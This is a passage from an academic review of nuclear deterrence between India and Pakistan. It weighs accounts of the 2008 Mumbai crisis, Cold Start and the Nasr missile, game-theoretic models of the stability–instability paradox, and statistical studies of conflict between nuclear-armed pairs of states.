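The role of the Pakistani state is more disputed. David Headley, an American of Pakistani origin, told an Indian court that he had made seven reconnaissance trips to Mumbai for Lashkar and for Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), Pakistan's military intelligence agency. He said the ISI had helped choose targets and train and equip the attackers. Shivshankar Menon, India's foreign secretary at the time, also writes that Pakistani army officers trained them. Pakistan insisted that the attackers had not acted for the state, and immediately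 after the attack the US government said publicly it had no evidence of state complicity. Headley's account, which came later, is strong evidence that parts of the ISI took part, but it cannot show who in the army's leadership approved the attack.

Pakistan's civilian government probably did not plan the Mumbai attack. President Asif Zardari, whose party had won elections that February, wanted better relations with India, and his foreign minister was in Delhi when the shooting began. The information minister lost her job after admitting that Kasab was Pakistani. So even a civilian leadership that wanted peace could be unable to stop attacks by groups the army had supported for years. Kapur makes a similar point about the 2001 and 2002 attacks. He argues that the groups grew under a policy that nuclear weapons had made safer for Pakistan, but does not claim that the government ordered the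 attacks.

### Why India chose diplomacy

According to the Belfer Center, Menon told the US ambassador that he had never seen such anger, and he shared it. In his book *Choices* (2016), he says he urged the government to retaliate visibly against Lashkar's headquarters at Muridke in Pakistani Punjab or its camps in Pakistani Kashmir. He also wanted covert action against the ISI. The military chiefs briefed Prime Minister Manmohan Singh on the options, and senior officials and ministers met repeatedly between 29 November and 2 December. Pranab Mukherjee, the foreign minister, said publicly that all options were open. The government decided against a strike, and Menon came to think it had been right.

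Most of his reasons concern what a strike would have achieved. The camps were tin sheds and huts that Lashkar could quickly rebuild. Muridke stood near hospitals and schools, so civilian casualties were almost certain. American missiles had hit al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan in 1998 with hardly any effect on the organisation. A strike would also have united Pakistanis behind an army that had become unpopular, weakened Zardari, and harmed the Indian economy during a global financial crisis. Foreign governments would have treated the matter as another quarrel between India and Pakistan and blamed both equally.

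Menon argues that India's restraint kept attention on the attackers. The UN Security Council put Lashkar leaders on its sanctions list, Saudi Arabia and the Gulf states cooperated more than they ever had, and other countries caught some suspects who travelled outside Pakistan. He admits that the results inside Pakistan were poor. The authorities there arrested only seven lower-level members of Lashkar, and the most senior of them ran the group's business from jail by mobile phone.

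Menon had reasons to defend a decision of the government he served, but he says he had argued against it, which makes his account more credible. He gives nuclear weapons some role. He recalls that officials discussed how the conflict might escalate, and he counts avoiding a probable war among the successes of restraint. He also writes that Pakistan's army responded to the attack by asking Washington and London to stop India from starting a war between two nuclear states. In his account, then, nuclear weapons restrained India partly by worrying foreign governments.

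Other Indian insiders gave the nuclear danger more weight. Sood found that people who were in Delhi at the time disagreed. Some thought Pakistan's willingness to use nuclear weapons first had deterred India, while others thought India relied on the United States to put pressure on Pakistan because it could not hit Lashkar's leaders precisely enough. Yusuf and Zeb quote the journalist Pranab Samanta, who wrote that fear of a disproportionate response, possibly a nuclear one, had prevented military action.

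Slow mobilisation cannot explain why India did not strike after the Mumbai attacks. India put its air force on alert and kept two army brigades near the border after an exercise, but it never began a general mobilisation, and the options Menon describes did not need a million men or a month of preparation. American pressure was not the whole cause either, because India told Washington that it was not planning military action. Pakistan, however, promised to respond "within minutes" and had already selected military sites in India to hit if India struck first. This threat of conventional retaliation would have made a limited strike risky even without nuclear weapons.

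Menon's forecast is better evidence about whether nuclear weapons prevented a strike. He wrote that no Indian government could make the same choice after another such attack and that a military response was inevitable. If Pakistan's nuclear weapons had been enough by themselves to prevent a limited strike in 2008, he would have had no reason to expect one next time, since Pakistan would still have those weapons. India did strike across the border after later attacks. This suggests that nuclear weapons made a large war unacceptable on both occasions, while doubts that a small strike would be useful and hopes of diplomatic gain did more to prevent one in 2008.

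In autumn 2008, shortly before the Mumbai attacks, Kapur argued that India had tolerated recent terrorism because it was less provocative than the attack on parliament, and that another attack on that scale might well bring a major military response. The Mumbai attacks were far worse, but India did not mobilise. Kapur's view that restraint came mostly from non-nuclear causes fits Menon's account, but he underestimated how strong those causes were.

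Pakistan's national security adviser recalled that its leaders saw a 50 to 60 percent chance of Indian military action. On 28 November Zardari took a call from an al-Qaeda prisoner in a Pakistani jail, who posed as Mukherjee and threatened an imminent attack. The Pakistani military prepared for war for some hours, until the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, confirmed that the call was a hoax. Two weeks later Indian jets entered Pakistani airspace, which forced Pakistan to scramble interceptors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Banking on an Outsider*. India called the intrusion inadvertent, and Pakistan publicly accepted this. Either incident could have started fighting that neither government had chosen, which is the kind of loss of control that worried Jervis.

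India's and Pakistan's directors of military operations spoke on 28 December, and the immediate danger passed. The Stimson Center's *The Unfinished Crisis* still described the crisis as unresolved and more attacks by militants trained in Pakistan as likely.

### Nuclear signals that were mostly noise

Yusuf and Zeb looked for signs that either side had prepared its nuclear weapons, or pretended to, in five crises from the 2001–02 standoff to the fighting of May 2025. They found no public evidence that Pakistan had taken any of the steps that would come before nuclear use. Both countries keep their weapons in a recessed posture, which means that either would need to take several preparatory steps before it could credibly threaten to use them. Yusuf and Zeb consider much of what outsiders called nuclear signalling, including the missile tests, to be "noise" meant to put India and foreign governments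 on notice.

Pakistan's conduct in 2001–02 was mixed. In December its foreign minister called the use of nuclear weapons inconceivable, and on 1 January the two governments exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities as usual. In January 2002 General Khalid Kidwai, who ran Pakistan's nuclear planning, told two visiting Italian physicists that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons if India took a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its land or air forces, strangled its economy, or pushed it into political collapse. These conditions were extreme, and Yusuf and Zeb think Kidwai wanted to reassure Western governments that Pakistan would not use the weapons early in a war. During the second peak Musharraf spoke cautiously, but Pakistan's ambassadors in Washington and at the United Nations pointed out that their country had no policy against using nuclear weapons first.

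The United States seems to have been the main audience for Pakistan's nuclear signals. Pakistan wanted Washington to be frightened enough to restrain India but not so frightened that it blamed Pakistan. After Mumbai, Pakistan stopped even alluding to nuclear weapons, because it was already on the defensive and India had made no nuclear threats.

Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022, so he has an interest in presenting his country as a responsible nuclear power. Public evidence also cannot rule out secret preparations, and unconfirmed reports in May 2002 described missile movements and unusual activity at Pakistani nuclear sites. The study does not cover the Kargil conflict, when, according to former White House official Bruce Riedel, American intelligence detected Pakistani nuclear preparations. Musharraf and India both denied this. But Sood, who writes from the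 Indian side and blames Pakistan for the attacks, also finds that leaders in both countries showed more restraint in nuclear words and actions than outsiders usually recognise.

Nuclear weapons could still have had an effect despite the lack of preparation. Mishra expected all-out war if India crossed the border, and Pakistan did not need to do anything to convince him. Pakistani leaders could also conclude that deterrence had worked without their taking much risk. Yusuf and Zeb say that these leaders came out of 2002 more confident in their weapons and in American mediation, and Mumbai renewed that confidence.

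### Cold Start, Nasr and the nuclear threshold

Indian officers took a different lesson from 2002 than Vajpayee did. Many thought the slow mobilisation had given Pakistan time to prepare and the United States time to intervene, and some resented a costly deployment that had left Pakistan unpunished. This led to a plan for limited war known as Cold Start. India would station offensive forces closer to the border and strengthen the defensive formations already there. Within 72 to 96 hours of an order, three to five battle groups of tanks, mechanised infantry and artillery would push 20 to 80 kilometres into Pakistan along a broad front. Kapur describes each group as the size of a division, while Sood describes each as the size of a brigade.

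The planners of Cold Start wanted to inflict serious losses, hold a shallow strip of territory to bargain with, and stop before Pakistan had reason to use nuclear weapons. They also wanted to act quickly enough to escape foreign pressure. Vijay Oberoi, a retired general who helped to develop the idea, told Kapur that it made politicians more likely to find the will to attack, because the army could mobilise before world opinion stopped them. The planners therefore assumed that slow mobilisation and diplomatic pressure had held India back in 2002, since moving faster would not have removed a fear of nuclear war.

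Indian officials said that the government had never adopted Cold Start, and in 2008 the army had barely begun to build the forces for it. After Mumbai, the government did not even threaten a limited war. Pakistan still took the idea seriously. One Pakistani general told Kapur that the plan was "meant to circumvent nuclear deterrence and warning time". Pakistan's defence attaché in Washington warned that the nuclear threshold would fall as India's conventional advantage grew. By Sultan's figures, India's defence budget rose from about 5.5 times Pakistan's in 2000–01 to 6.6 times in 2012–13.

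Pakistan responded to Cold Start with the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of about 70 kilometres. The missile is part of a policy Pakistan calls full spectrum deterrence, which uses nuclear weapons to deter attacks at every level, from a border incursion to all-out war. Kidwai's 2002 conditions had left room for an Indian attack that took little territory, and Cold Start was designed to be such an attack. With the Nasr, Pakistan could threaten nuclear use against a few armoured columns just inside its border. Sood compares this to NATO's Cold War reliance on first use against a stronger conventional army. He argues that the threat allowed Pakistan to keep supporting attacks on India while blocking India's response.

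India wanted more room to use conventional force below the nuclear threshold, and Pakistan wanted to remove that room by lowering the threshold. India's approach was risky even under Kidwai's original conditions for nuclear use. A shallow advance might avoid taking a large part of Pakistan's territory, but both Cold Start and the 2002 plan aimed to inflict heavy losses on Pakistani forces, and the destruction of a large part of those forces was another of his conditions. An Indian commander who did very well could cross the threshold without meaning to.

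Pakistan's threat is also open to doubt. If Indian troops had already crossed the border, the Nasr would probably explode on Pakistani soil. Sood writes that India makes no distinction between tactical and strategic nuclear weapons, so Pakistan would have to expect the same retaliation for a small nuclear strike as for a large one. Two Indian supporters of Cold Start told Kapur they were not worried. One said that India never crossed Pakistan's strategic red lines in war games. The other, Arun Sahgal, conceded that the doctrine would force Pakistan to lower its threshold, but did not believe Pakistan would go through with it. Kapur also spoke to a senior American defence official in Delhi, who thought nobody could calibrate a conventional war and a nuclear exchange in this way.

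## Too much stability or too little: the dispute over the mechanism, 2005–2017

With the Nasr, Pakistan threatened early nuclear use to prevent a limited war, as NATO had done in Europe. Yet Pakistan had itself sent soldiers to Kargil and supported militants in Kashmir. Snyder's version of the paradox doesn't clearly explain why a government that starts small wars would make them more likely to turn nuclear. Kapur had offered an explanation in 2005, before the Nasr existed. He argued that in South Asia, some danger of nuclear war makes small wars possible.

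### Why the weaker side wants some danger

When Kapur wrote, nearly every scholar of the region blamed the paradox for the violence between India and Pakistan, but he noticed that they did not agree on how it worked. Ganguly and the political scientist Lowell Dittmer thought that fear of nuclear escalation allowed violence. Waltz and Scott Sagan, who disagreed about most questions about nuclear weapons, both thought that violence was possible because leaders did not expect it to escalate to the nuclear level.

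Kapur re-examined Cold War Europe to find out which version of the paradox was the original. There, a low risk of nuclear escalation favoured an attack only because the Soviet Union appeared to have the stronger army. If it had been weaker than NATO, it would have expected to lose, and the same low risk would have given it no reason to attack.

Pakistan is in that weaker position. By Kapur's figures, India had about 1.17 million active soldiers against Pakistan's 550,000, twice as many combat aircraft and 1.7 times as many main battle tanks. Three weeks into a crisis, India could have about 25 divisions near the border against Pakistan's 21. After six weeks, India could have 28. Kapur concedes that these ratios are not overwhelming, but he thinks India could still drive tanks into southern Punjab and, over several months, cut Pakistan's main lines of communication and win decisively.

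If both governments were sure that a full-scale war would stay conventional, India could answer a raid in Kashmir with a full invasion, and Pakistan would be foolish to launch the raid. Foreign governments would also have less reason to mediate, which would remove another of Pakistan's motives for raiding. Pakistan can risk limited attacks only if India believes that a full-scale war might turn nuclear.

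The argument depends on a distinction between limited and full-scale conflict. Kapur calls a conflict limited if guerrillas or proxies fight it, or if regular armies do not cross an official border on a scale that could bring the loser catastrophic defeat. A full-scale conflict does threaten such a defeat. Pakistan needs the nuclear risk to be low in a limited conflict and substantial in a full-scale one, since its own raid would otherwise be too dangerous. It can then attack on a small scale and leave India to decide whether to start the larger war. Schelling called this leaving the opponent the "last clear chance" to avoid disaster.

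Kapur thought more nuclear danger meant more violence only up to a point, because Pakistan would not raid if even a border raid would probably lead to nuclear war. He also accepted that habits within the Pakistani army, such as overrating what nuclear weapons could achieve, had contributed to the violence, though he thought much of it would probably have happened without those habits.

Arms control that makes nuclear war less likely could encourage attacks in Kashmir if Waltz and Sagan are right, but if Kapur is right, it would discourage them by exposing Pakistan to Indian retaliation. Kapur drew the same lesson for North Korea and Iran, assuming that a new nuclear state might be weak and unhappy with its borders.

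He found some support in the years after Kargil. Indian leaders came to think Pakistan had exaggerated the nuclear danger. Fernandes reasoned that India would lose part of its population in a nuclear exchange while Pakistan might be "completely wiped out", so Pakistan would not start one. India then threatened a limited war in 2001–02, but within two years the countries had a ceasefire and were holding talks, so greater confidence in strategic stability had not led to more fighting.

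This evidence is thin, as Kapur partly acknowledged. He also attributed the thaw to foreign pressure, India's new willingness to discuss Kashmir, and the scandal over A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who had sold nuclear technology abroad. India's home ministry counted 4,522 terrorist incidents in Indian Kashmir in 2001 and 4,038 in 2002. That is a fall of only 11 percent in the year of the largest mobilisation in Indian history, and the Mumbai attacks followed six years later.

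Indian confidence also had a limit. Malik described the policy after the standoff as "All-out conventional war, no. Limited conventional war, yes." He still thought a full-scale war too dangerous, and in Kapur's account that belief protects Pakistan. India had changed its view only of the smaller wars it might fight in reply.

### Red lines or brinkmanship

Political scientists have since named the two versions "red-line" and "brinkmanship." In the red-line version, each side knows roughly what would provoke nuclear use and thinks it can fight safely below that point. In the brinkmanship version, fighting always carries some risk of getting out of control, and a state can use this risk to make the other side back down.

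The readings imply different winners. If nuclear escalation is remote, nuclear weapons have little influence on a limited war, and the side with better local forces should win. If both sides fear escalation, the side with more resolve, meaning the one willing to run the higher risk, should win. A weak state can therefore gain from brinkmanship. On the red-line reading, however, it should attack only where it has a local advantage, and it should gain nothing from nuclear threats because nobody would believe them.

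Kargil fits each reading in part. The outcome followed the balance of forces, since India retook the heights after moving in far more infantry. Kapur puts its strength in the sector at under ten battalions in May and over fifty in late July. Pakistan's motives look more like brinkmanship, since its planners apparently relied on fear of a wider war to restrain India and bring in mediators. India's decision to stay behind the Line of Control fits both readings, because an army that respects a known red line behaves much like one that fears unpredictable escalation.

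The readings can both apply in the same crisis, because a crisis usually involves several possible attacks. In Kapur's account, Pakistani leaders think their own raid is fairly safe but an Indian invasion would not be. They hold the red-line belief about the raid and the brinkmanship belief about the invasion. Some scholars conclude that the readings exclude each other, and for a single attack they are correct, since a leader cannot believe that an attack is almost certain to stay conventional and also count on its nuclear risk to frighten the enemy.

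### Replies to Kapur

Ganguly disagreed with Kapur in 2008 more about the result than about the mechanism. Both saw fear of nuclear war behind India's restraint, but Ganguly concluded that deterrence in South Asia was robust, while Kapur put more weight on the attacks that had made restraint necessary. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* summarizes their debate as being about whether the 1998 tests had prompted the conflicts or the conflicts had happened in spite of them. A scholar could take either side of that question without choosing between red lines and brinkmanship.

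A 2013 reply challenged Kapur more directly, defending the paradox as an explanation for South Asia and holding that the region closely resembled Cold War Europe. It argued on psychological grounds that instability may encourage challenges for a while, but a leader who goes through a dangerous crisis may become more cautious afterwards. Musharraf may have moderated his policy towards India because of his experience of the ten-month mobilisation of 2001–02. A European parallel would be Khrushchev, who largely stopped threatening Berlin after the Cuban missile crisis.

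This explanation covers the same thaw that Kapur attributed in part to Indian threats. A frightened Musharraf, a more confident India and American pressure would each have produced a quieter border in 2003, so we cannot tell from the thaw which of them mattered. The explanations do have different implications for later years. If caution came from Musharraf's own experience, it would not necessarily have outlasted him, and the Mumbai attacks came three months after he left office. But nobody has shown that Pakistan's leaders ordered those attacks, so they are a poor test of the leaders' caution.

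### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation shows why Kapur's conclusion reverses the European one. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate anything in South Asia.

Suppose full-scale retaliation would gain the defender 10, and nuclear war would mean a loss of 1,000 for either country. If full-scale war turns nuclear with probability p, retaliation is worth 10 − 1,000p to the defender, which is positive only if p is below 1 percent.

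A weaker challenger can gain 5 from a limited attack, but it would lose badly if the defender retaliated in full. Let q be the probability that the limited attack itself leads to nuclear war. The challenger needs p above 1 percent, so that the defender holds back, and q below 0.5 percent, so that 5 − 1,000q is positive.

A stronger challenger values victory in a full-scale war at 10. It faces the risk p in that war, so the challenger attacks only if p is below 1 percent.

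| p (full-scale war turns nuclear) | q (limited attack turns nuclear) | Weaker challenger | Stronger challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.2% | Does not attack, because the defender would retaliate | Attacks, with an expected gain of 5 |
| 2% | 0.2% | Attacks, with an expected gain of 3 | Does not attack, because it would expect to lose 10 |
| 2% | 0.7% | Does not attack, because it would expect to lose 2 | Does not attack |

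Lowering p from 2 percent to 0.5 percent stops the weaker challenger from attacking but allows the stronger one to attack. The last row shows Kapur's limit, where even a raid is too risky. A stronger state could also settle for a limited attack. It would need only a low q, since it has less to fear from its neighbour's army.

The 1 percent threshold depends on the chosen values. If the loss from nuclear war were set at 10,000, the defender would hold back whenever p was above 0.1 percent. No government can measure such probabilities, and the two governments may estimate them differently. With a 1 percent threshold, a weaker challenger that believes the defender sees a 2 percent risk will attack. If the defender sees a 0.5 percent risk, it will retaliate in full, and the two countries will have a major war that the challenger thought impossible.

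The defender may also have an option between doing nothing and retaliating in full. Suppose a limited retaliation would gain it 4, with a 0.2 percent risk of nuclear war. The expected value is 2, so the defender would do it even if p were very high. That was roughly the hope behind Cold Start. The challenger could restore its protection by raising that risk above 0.4 percent, and the Nasr was an attempt to do something like this.

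*Threading the Needle* (2025), an article on how nuclear-armed states coerce one another with conventional forces, sets two conditions for success. The state needs a conventional operation that can achieve its military aim without crossing certain escalation thresholds, and a strong ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The strong arsenal is meant to keep the risk of limited retaliation low by making the other side reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The harder requirement is knowing where the thresholds are.

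### Powell's model of force and risk

Game theorists had usually described brinkmanship as a contest in which each side accepts more and more risk of disaster until one gives up. In these models, the side with more resolve wins and the size of the armies hardly matters. Robert Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, objected that the models' designers had simply assumed that armies did not matter. In some real crises, leaders could use more force only by accepting more danger.

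In Powell's model, a challenger decides how much military power to bring to a dispute. More power improves its chance of winning if the fighting stays conventional, but also makes the confrontation more likely to turn nuclear. The defender can give in or resist, and can also raise the risk. Each side's resolve is the most risk it will run, and neither side knows the other's resolve exactly.

The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved of the two. A large attack on a determined opponent would create a risk that the challenger would probably be the first to find unbearable. This may explain why Pakistan sent a modest, disguised force to Kargil and kept its reserves and air force out of the battle.

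Powell also found that when the balance becomes less stable, meaning that each addition of force raises nuclear risk by more, conflict at high levels of violence becomes less likely and conflict at low levels becomes more likely. A simplified example on the same scale as before suggests why. Suppose a challenger could gain 10 with a large attack at a 0.3 percent risk of nuclear war, or 5 with a small attack at 0.1 percent. The large attack is worth 7 and the small one 4, so the challenger chooses the large one. If both risks triple, the large attack is worth 1 and the small one 2, so the challenger chooses the small one. This example leaves out the defender's choices, which Powell's model includes.

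Snyder and Kapur can both be right if they were writing about different levels of violence. Snyder feared that a stable nuclear balance would make a major conventional war in Europe more likely, and in Powell's model more stability does have that effect. Kapur was explaining raids and insurgency, which become more likely in the model when stability falls. If so, strategists who ask whether nuclear stability encourages "lower-level conflict" have to specify which level of violence they mean.

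The model also allows for actual fighting. Raising the nuclear risk does a defender no harm unless war breaks out, so a less resolute defender could do the same as a bluff. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025), a later critique, points out that Powell's resolute defender can distinguish itself only by sometimes going to war.

### Four kinds of nuclear crisis

Neither reading has to apply to every nuclear crisis. A classification published in 2019 sorts crises by whether either side has a strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first and whether leaders can control escalation. A side may have that incentive, for instance, because its army is much weaker or its arsenal might not survive an attack. Escalation is easier to control when leaders have a firm hold on their own nuclear forces, can talk to each other and understand the red lines, and when the fighting stays away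 from nuclear weapons.

| Type of crisis | Strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first | Leaders can control escalation | What mainly decides the outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability–instability | No | Yes | Conventional forces | India and China at Doklam, 2017 |
| Staircase | Yes | Yes | Conventional forces, then nuclear forces if fighting nears the nuclear threshold | Kargil, 1999 |
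| Brinkmanship | No | No | Resolve | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 |
| Firestorm | Yes | No | Nuclear forces | A possible US–North Korean crisis |

Doklam comes closest to the paradox as the red-line reading describes it. Chinese and Indian troops faced each other over disputed land near the border with Bhutan, both countries had promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and neither showed much fear that the standoff would turn nuclear. On that reading, governments would enter such crises fairly often and over minor interests, because the danger is low. In the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, a Soviet submarine commander took American depth charges for an attack and ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev controlled whether he fired it.

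The classification may explain why statistical studies of nuclear weapons and conflict reach different results, since they mix crises that work in different ways. Its weakness is that someone has to decide which type each crisis is, and Kargil is hard to classify. Pakistan did have an incentive to threaten first use. When Malik told Vajpayee that he might need to open a second front, Vajpayee reportedly answered, "but General Sahib, they have a nuclear bomb!" That reply is hard to reconcile with his later statement to Kapur that he had not feared a nuclear response.

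The case for calling the Kargil war controllable is less convincing. It rests on India's civilian control of its weapons, the small battlefield, regular calls between the two governments, and clear Pakistani red lines. But the main evidence for clear red lines is the list of conditions that Kidwai gave his Italian visitors in January 2002, so Indian leaders in 1999 had to guess what they were. Pakistan also seems to have given its officers more authority over nuclear weapons than India did, which raises the risk of unauthorised use. If these doubts are justified, Kargil was closer to a firestorm than to a staircase, and India's caution was better founded.

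### Whether more force means more risk

Powell assumed that every addition of conventional force makes nuclear war more likely. Schram instead assumed that the risk grows with the length of the war. Conventional wars can turn nuclear through false alarms, navigation errors, or attacks that damage the enemy's nuclear command system, and a longer war gives these more chances to happen. Evenly matched armies tend to fight longer, so he treats a lopsided war as less likely to turn nuclear than an even one.

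In his model a defender first decides how strong a force to deploy. A challenger then decides whether to challenge, and the defender either gives way or fights. Let w be the defender's chance of winning a conventional war. The probability that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

n / (n + α / (w(1 − w))),

where n measures how prone the conflict is to nuclear accidents and misjudgements, and α measures how quickly conventional fighting tends to end. The product w(1 − w) is largest, at 0.25, when the odds are even. It falls to 0.09 when one side has a 90 percent chance of winning. As long as n is small, an even war is therefore nearly three times as likely to turn nuclear as a very uneven one.

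In Schram's model, greater nuclear danger makes war rarer, as advocates of a nuclear peace would expect. But a defender that does prepare to fight may deploy a larger force than it otherwise would, to finish quickly, whereas Powell's model predicts only restraint. Schram therefore suggests that the paradox may not appear where aggressive moves reduce the risk of escalation.

Another of his results comes close to Kapur's argument. To deter a challenger, a defender must be willing to fight and must make fighting not worthwhile for the challenger. Nuclear danger makes war worse for both. If both care a great deal about the disputed territory, the added danger discourages the challenger, and the defender can manage with a smaller army. If both care less, the defender may lose its willingness to fight and then need a larger army to make a war worth the risk. When that army costs too much, the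 challenger can take the territory unopposed. More nuclear instability then leads to more successful challenges but fewer wars. Pakistan may have hoped to take territory without a fight at Kargil, but India cared enough to fight for the heights.

Schram applies the idea of decisive force to India's decision in August 2019 to end the special autonomy of Indian Kashmir. India sent 40,000 to 45,000 more soldiers and police, bringing its forces there to about 100,000, and cut off telephones and the internet. Pakistan protested, but its prime minister, Imran Khan, asked his critics whether they wanted him to go to war. Schram thinks India may have sent so many forces partly to prevent a long and dangerous conflict with Pakistan, though he admits that nobody outside the government has seen its deliberations. India also expected resistance from Kashmiris, so it would have sent troops and imposed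 curfews even if Pakistan had no nuclear weapons.

He has a somewhat better source for his other main case, the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956. Khrushchev told his son that events had moved so fast that the Americans possibly had no time to intervene. But Khrushchev was describing an advantage of speed that he noticed afterwards, which does not show that fear of nuclear war made him send a larger force.

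The assumption about time is weakest in the kind of war Cold Start's planners had in mind. Schram limits his model to disputes in which neither country's survival is at stake, and leaves to later work whether rapid decisions or a larger opening attack might raise the nuclear risk. A quick Indian victory over a large part of the Pakistani army would end the conventional fighting sooner, but would also meet one of Kidwai's conditions for nuclear use.

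## Counting conflicts between nuclear states, 2009–2021

Powell, Schram, and Kroenig and Trager reach different conclusions partly because they make different assumptions about how a conventional war turns nuclear. Another way to judge the paradox is to count conflicts. If nuclear weapons encourage smaller conflicts, two states that both have them should clash more often than they would have without them.

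Most researchers identify clashes using the Militarized Interstate Dispute data, a record of cases in which one state threatened, displayed or used military force against another, up to full war. They usually treat each pair of countries in each year as one observation, so India and Pakistan contribute 21 observations from 1990 to 2010. It is harder to estimate how often the two would have clashed without nuclear weapons, which researchers do using data on other pairs of countries or on the same pair in earlier years.

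### Comparing nuclear dyads with everyone else

In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009), Robert Rauchhaus compared all pairs of countries and measured low-level disputes separately from wars. When only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons, disputes and wars were both more likely. When both had them, war was much less likely, but the two states took more risks in less intense disputes. Rauchhaus concluded that the stability–instability paradox was real.

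The published figures imply that nuclear dyads were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs of countries. The historical record rules out a ratio that large. By 2010, nuclear dyads had accumulated about 1,100 pair-years, and India and Pakistan had fought at Kargil in one of them. Even if every other pair had been at war every year, their rate of war would have been only about 1,100 times as high as that of nuclear dyads.

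Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller (2013) reran the analysis with Rauchhaus's data and code. They reproduced his published numbers but reported that a computational error had exaggerated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. With better methods, pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs. Bell and Miller point out that nuclear states have other reasons not to fight each other, since most are far apart and a conventional war between great powers would be very destructive anyway.

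Bell and Miller's correction to the result on smaller conflicts matters more for the paradox. States often acquire nuclear weapons because they already have a dangerous enemy, so comparing India and Pakistan after 1990 with the average pair of countries wrongly attributes to the weapons a hostility that began in 1947. When Bell and Miller accounted for how much each pair had fought before both states had nuclear weapons, the extra low-level conflict disappeared. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) reports that nuclear dyads were neither significantly more nor significantly less belligerent at low levels, though with so few nuclear dyads, a real but moderate effect could easily go undetected. Bell and Miller also allow that nuclear weapons may deter particular kinds of war, such as wars of conquest.

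They did find more low-level conflict between nuclear states and states without nuclear weapons. They thought the most plausible reason was that a new nuclear power expands its interests and gets into disputes with countries it has not fought before. They saw no regular pattern of states using nuclear weapons as a shield to attack stronger opponents that had previously deterred them. Kapur thinks Pakistan did exactly this, but the opponents in this part of their analysis had no nuclear weapons, so the result is only weak evidence against his account of a weak nuclear state facing a strong one.

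Even this finding may depend on the method. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) reanalyzed Bell and Miller's data and traced the finding to their use of every pair of countries and to a model that pooled those pairs despite large differences between them. When those differences were handled in other ways, the evidence that nuclear weapons embolden their owners weakened, while nuclear states were consistently less likely to become targets in military disputes. *Nuclear Weapons as Shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) had instead examined international crises between 1945 and 2000. It found that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred, but that the opponents of nuclear states were more restrained about turning to violence.

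### Who is in the comparison

Bell and Miller still compared pairs of nuclear states with all other pairs of countries. Bailo and Goldsmith think this is the wrong comparison. Their data cover 167 countries from 1954 to 2010, with 14,566 pairs and 566,221 pair-years. They scored each pair's conflict in each year by combining the level of hostility with the number of soldiers killed. Scores run from 0 for a year without a dispute to 7 for the worst wars, and about 99.5 percent of pair-years scored 0.

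| Pairs of countries, 1954–2010 | Number of pairs | Mean conflict score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state had nuclear weapons | 13,813 | 0.01 |
| One state had nuclear weapons | 1,627 | 0.04 |
| Both states had nuclear weapons | 44 | 0.25 |
| India and Pakistan, from 1990 | 1 | 3.54 |

On these averages, nuclear dyads look 25 times as violent as pairs without nuclear weapons. But the comparison group consists mostly of pairs like Tanzania and Turkey, which have no reason to fight with or without nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith observe that a pooled analysis counts Botswana and Costa Rica as much as India and Pakistan. The nuclear group has the same problem, since 25 of its 44 dyads had no conflict and some of those, such as France and Britain, are allies.

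The average of 0.25 also depends on very few relationships. After India and Pakistan, the highest scores are for the United States and China (1.09), the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia (1.00), the United States and Pakistan (0.93), and the Soviet Union or Russia and China (0.80). Weighted by the number of years each dyad lasted, these four and India and Pakistan account for roughly 85 percent of the recorded conflict between nuclear states. The other 39 dyads average about 0.04, the same as pairs in which only one state had nuclear weapons. The claim that nuclear dyads are prone to conflict therefore rests mostly on five relationships, and in several of them the hostility is older than the second country's bomb. For example, American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea more than a decade before China's first nuclear test.

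### Stable and unstable nuclear dyads

Kroenig and Trager avoid the comparison with Tanzania and Turkey by leaving out countries without nuclear weapons. They also argue that earlier studies tested the wrong thing. Snyder wrote about the stability of the nuclear balance, which varies among nuclear states, so the right test is whether the more stable dyads have more conflict.

Their model states the condition exactly. Two states dispute something worth 1 in total, and State 1 currently holds a share q of it. State 1 would win a conventional war with probability p, at a cost c, so the war is worth p − c. If it struck first with nuclear weapons, it would win with probability b. The more of the enemy's arsenal it could destroy, the higher b would be. A first strike is worth

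b − N(1 − b),

where N is the cost of a failed strike. State 1 starts a conventional war only if the war is worth more than q and neither state would then prefer to strike first.

Suppose that q is 0.4, p is 0.6, c is 0.1 and N is 10. A conventional war is then worth 0.5 to State 1, more than the 0.4 it already has. If b is 0.6, a first strike is worth −3.4, so State 1 can attack and expect the war to stay conventional, provided that State 2 is in a similar position. If b is 0.97, a first strike is worth 0.67. Both governments then expect any conventional war to turn nuclear, so State 1 does better not to attack. The threshold with these numbers is a b of about 0.95, so conventional war is too dangerous only if either state is nearly sure of disarming the other. Leaders in this model choose nuclear war deliberately, whereas in Schram's model it starts by accident and no conventional war is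 entirely safe.

Kroenig and Trager counted disputes between nuclear states from 1950 to 1992. They classed a pair of states as stable in a given year if each could reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland by missile, bomber or submarine. Disputes were more frequent between stable pairs, with 32 in 306 pair-years (10 percent), compared with 14 in 318 (4 percent) for unstable pairs. If stability made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4 times in 1,000.

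After adjusting for distance, the conventional balance, democracy and trade, Kroenig and Trager estimated that moving from an unstable to a stable balance raised the yearly probability of a dispute from 0.0005 to 0.005, an increase of about 950 percent. That percentage is less precise than it looks, because the 95 percent interval runs from nearly zero to 0.034 for stable dyads and from nearly zero to 0.004 for unstable ones. The direction of the effect was steadier than its size. It stayed the same when they also treated a dyad as unstable if one side held at least 75 percent of the warheads, and when they used a graded index of stability. It also held when they removed the United States and the Soviet Union, and India and Pakistan, from the data.

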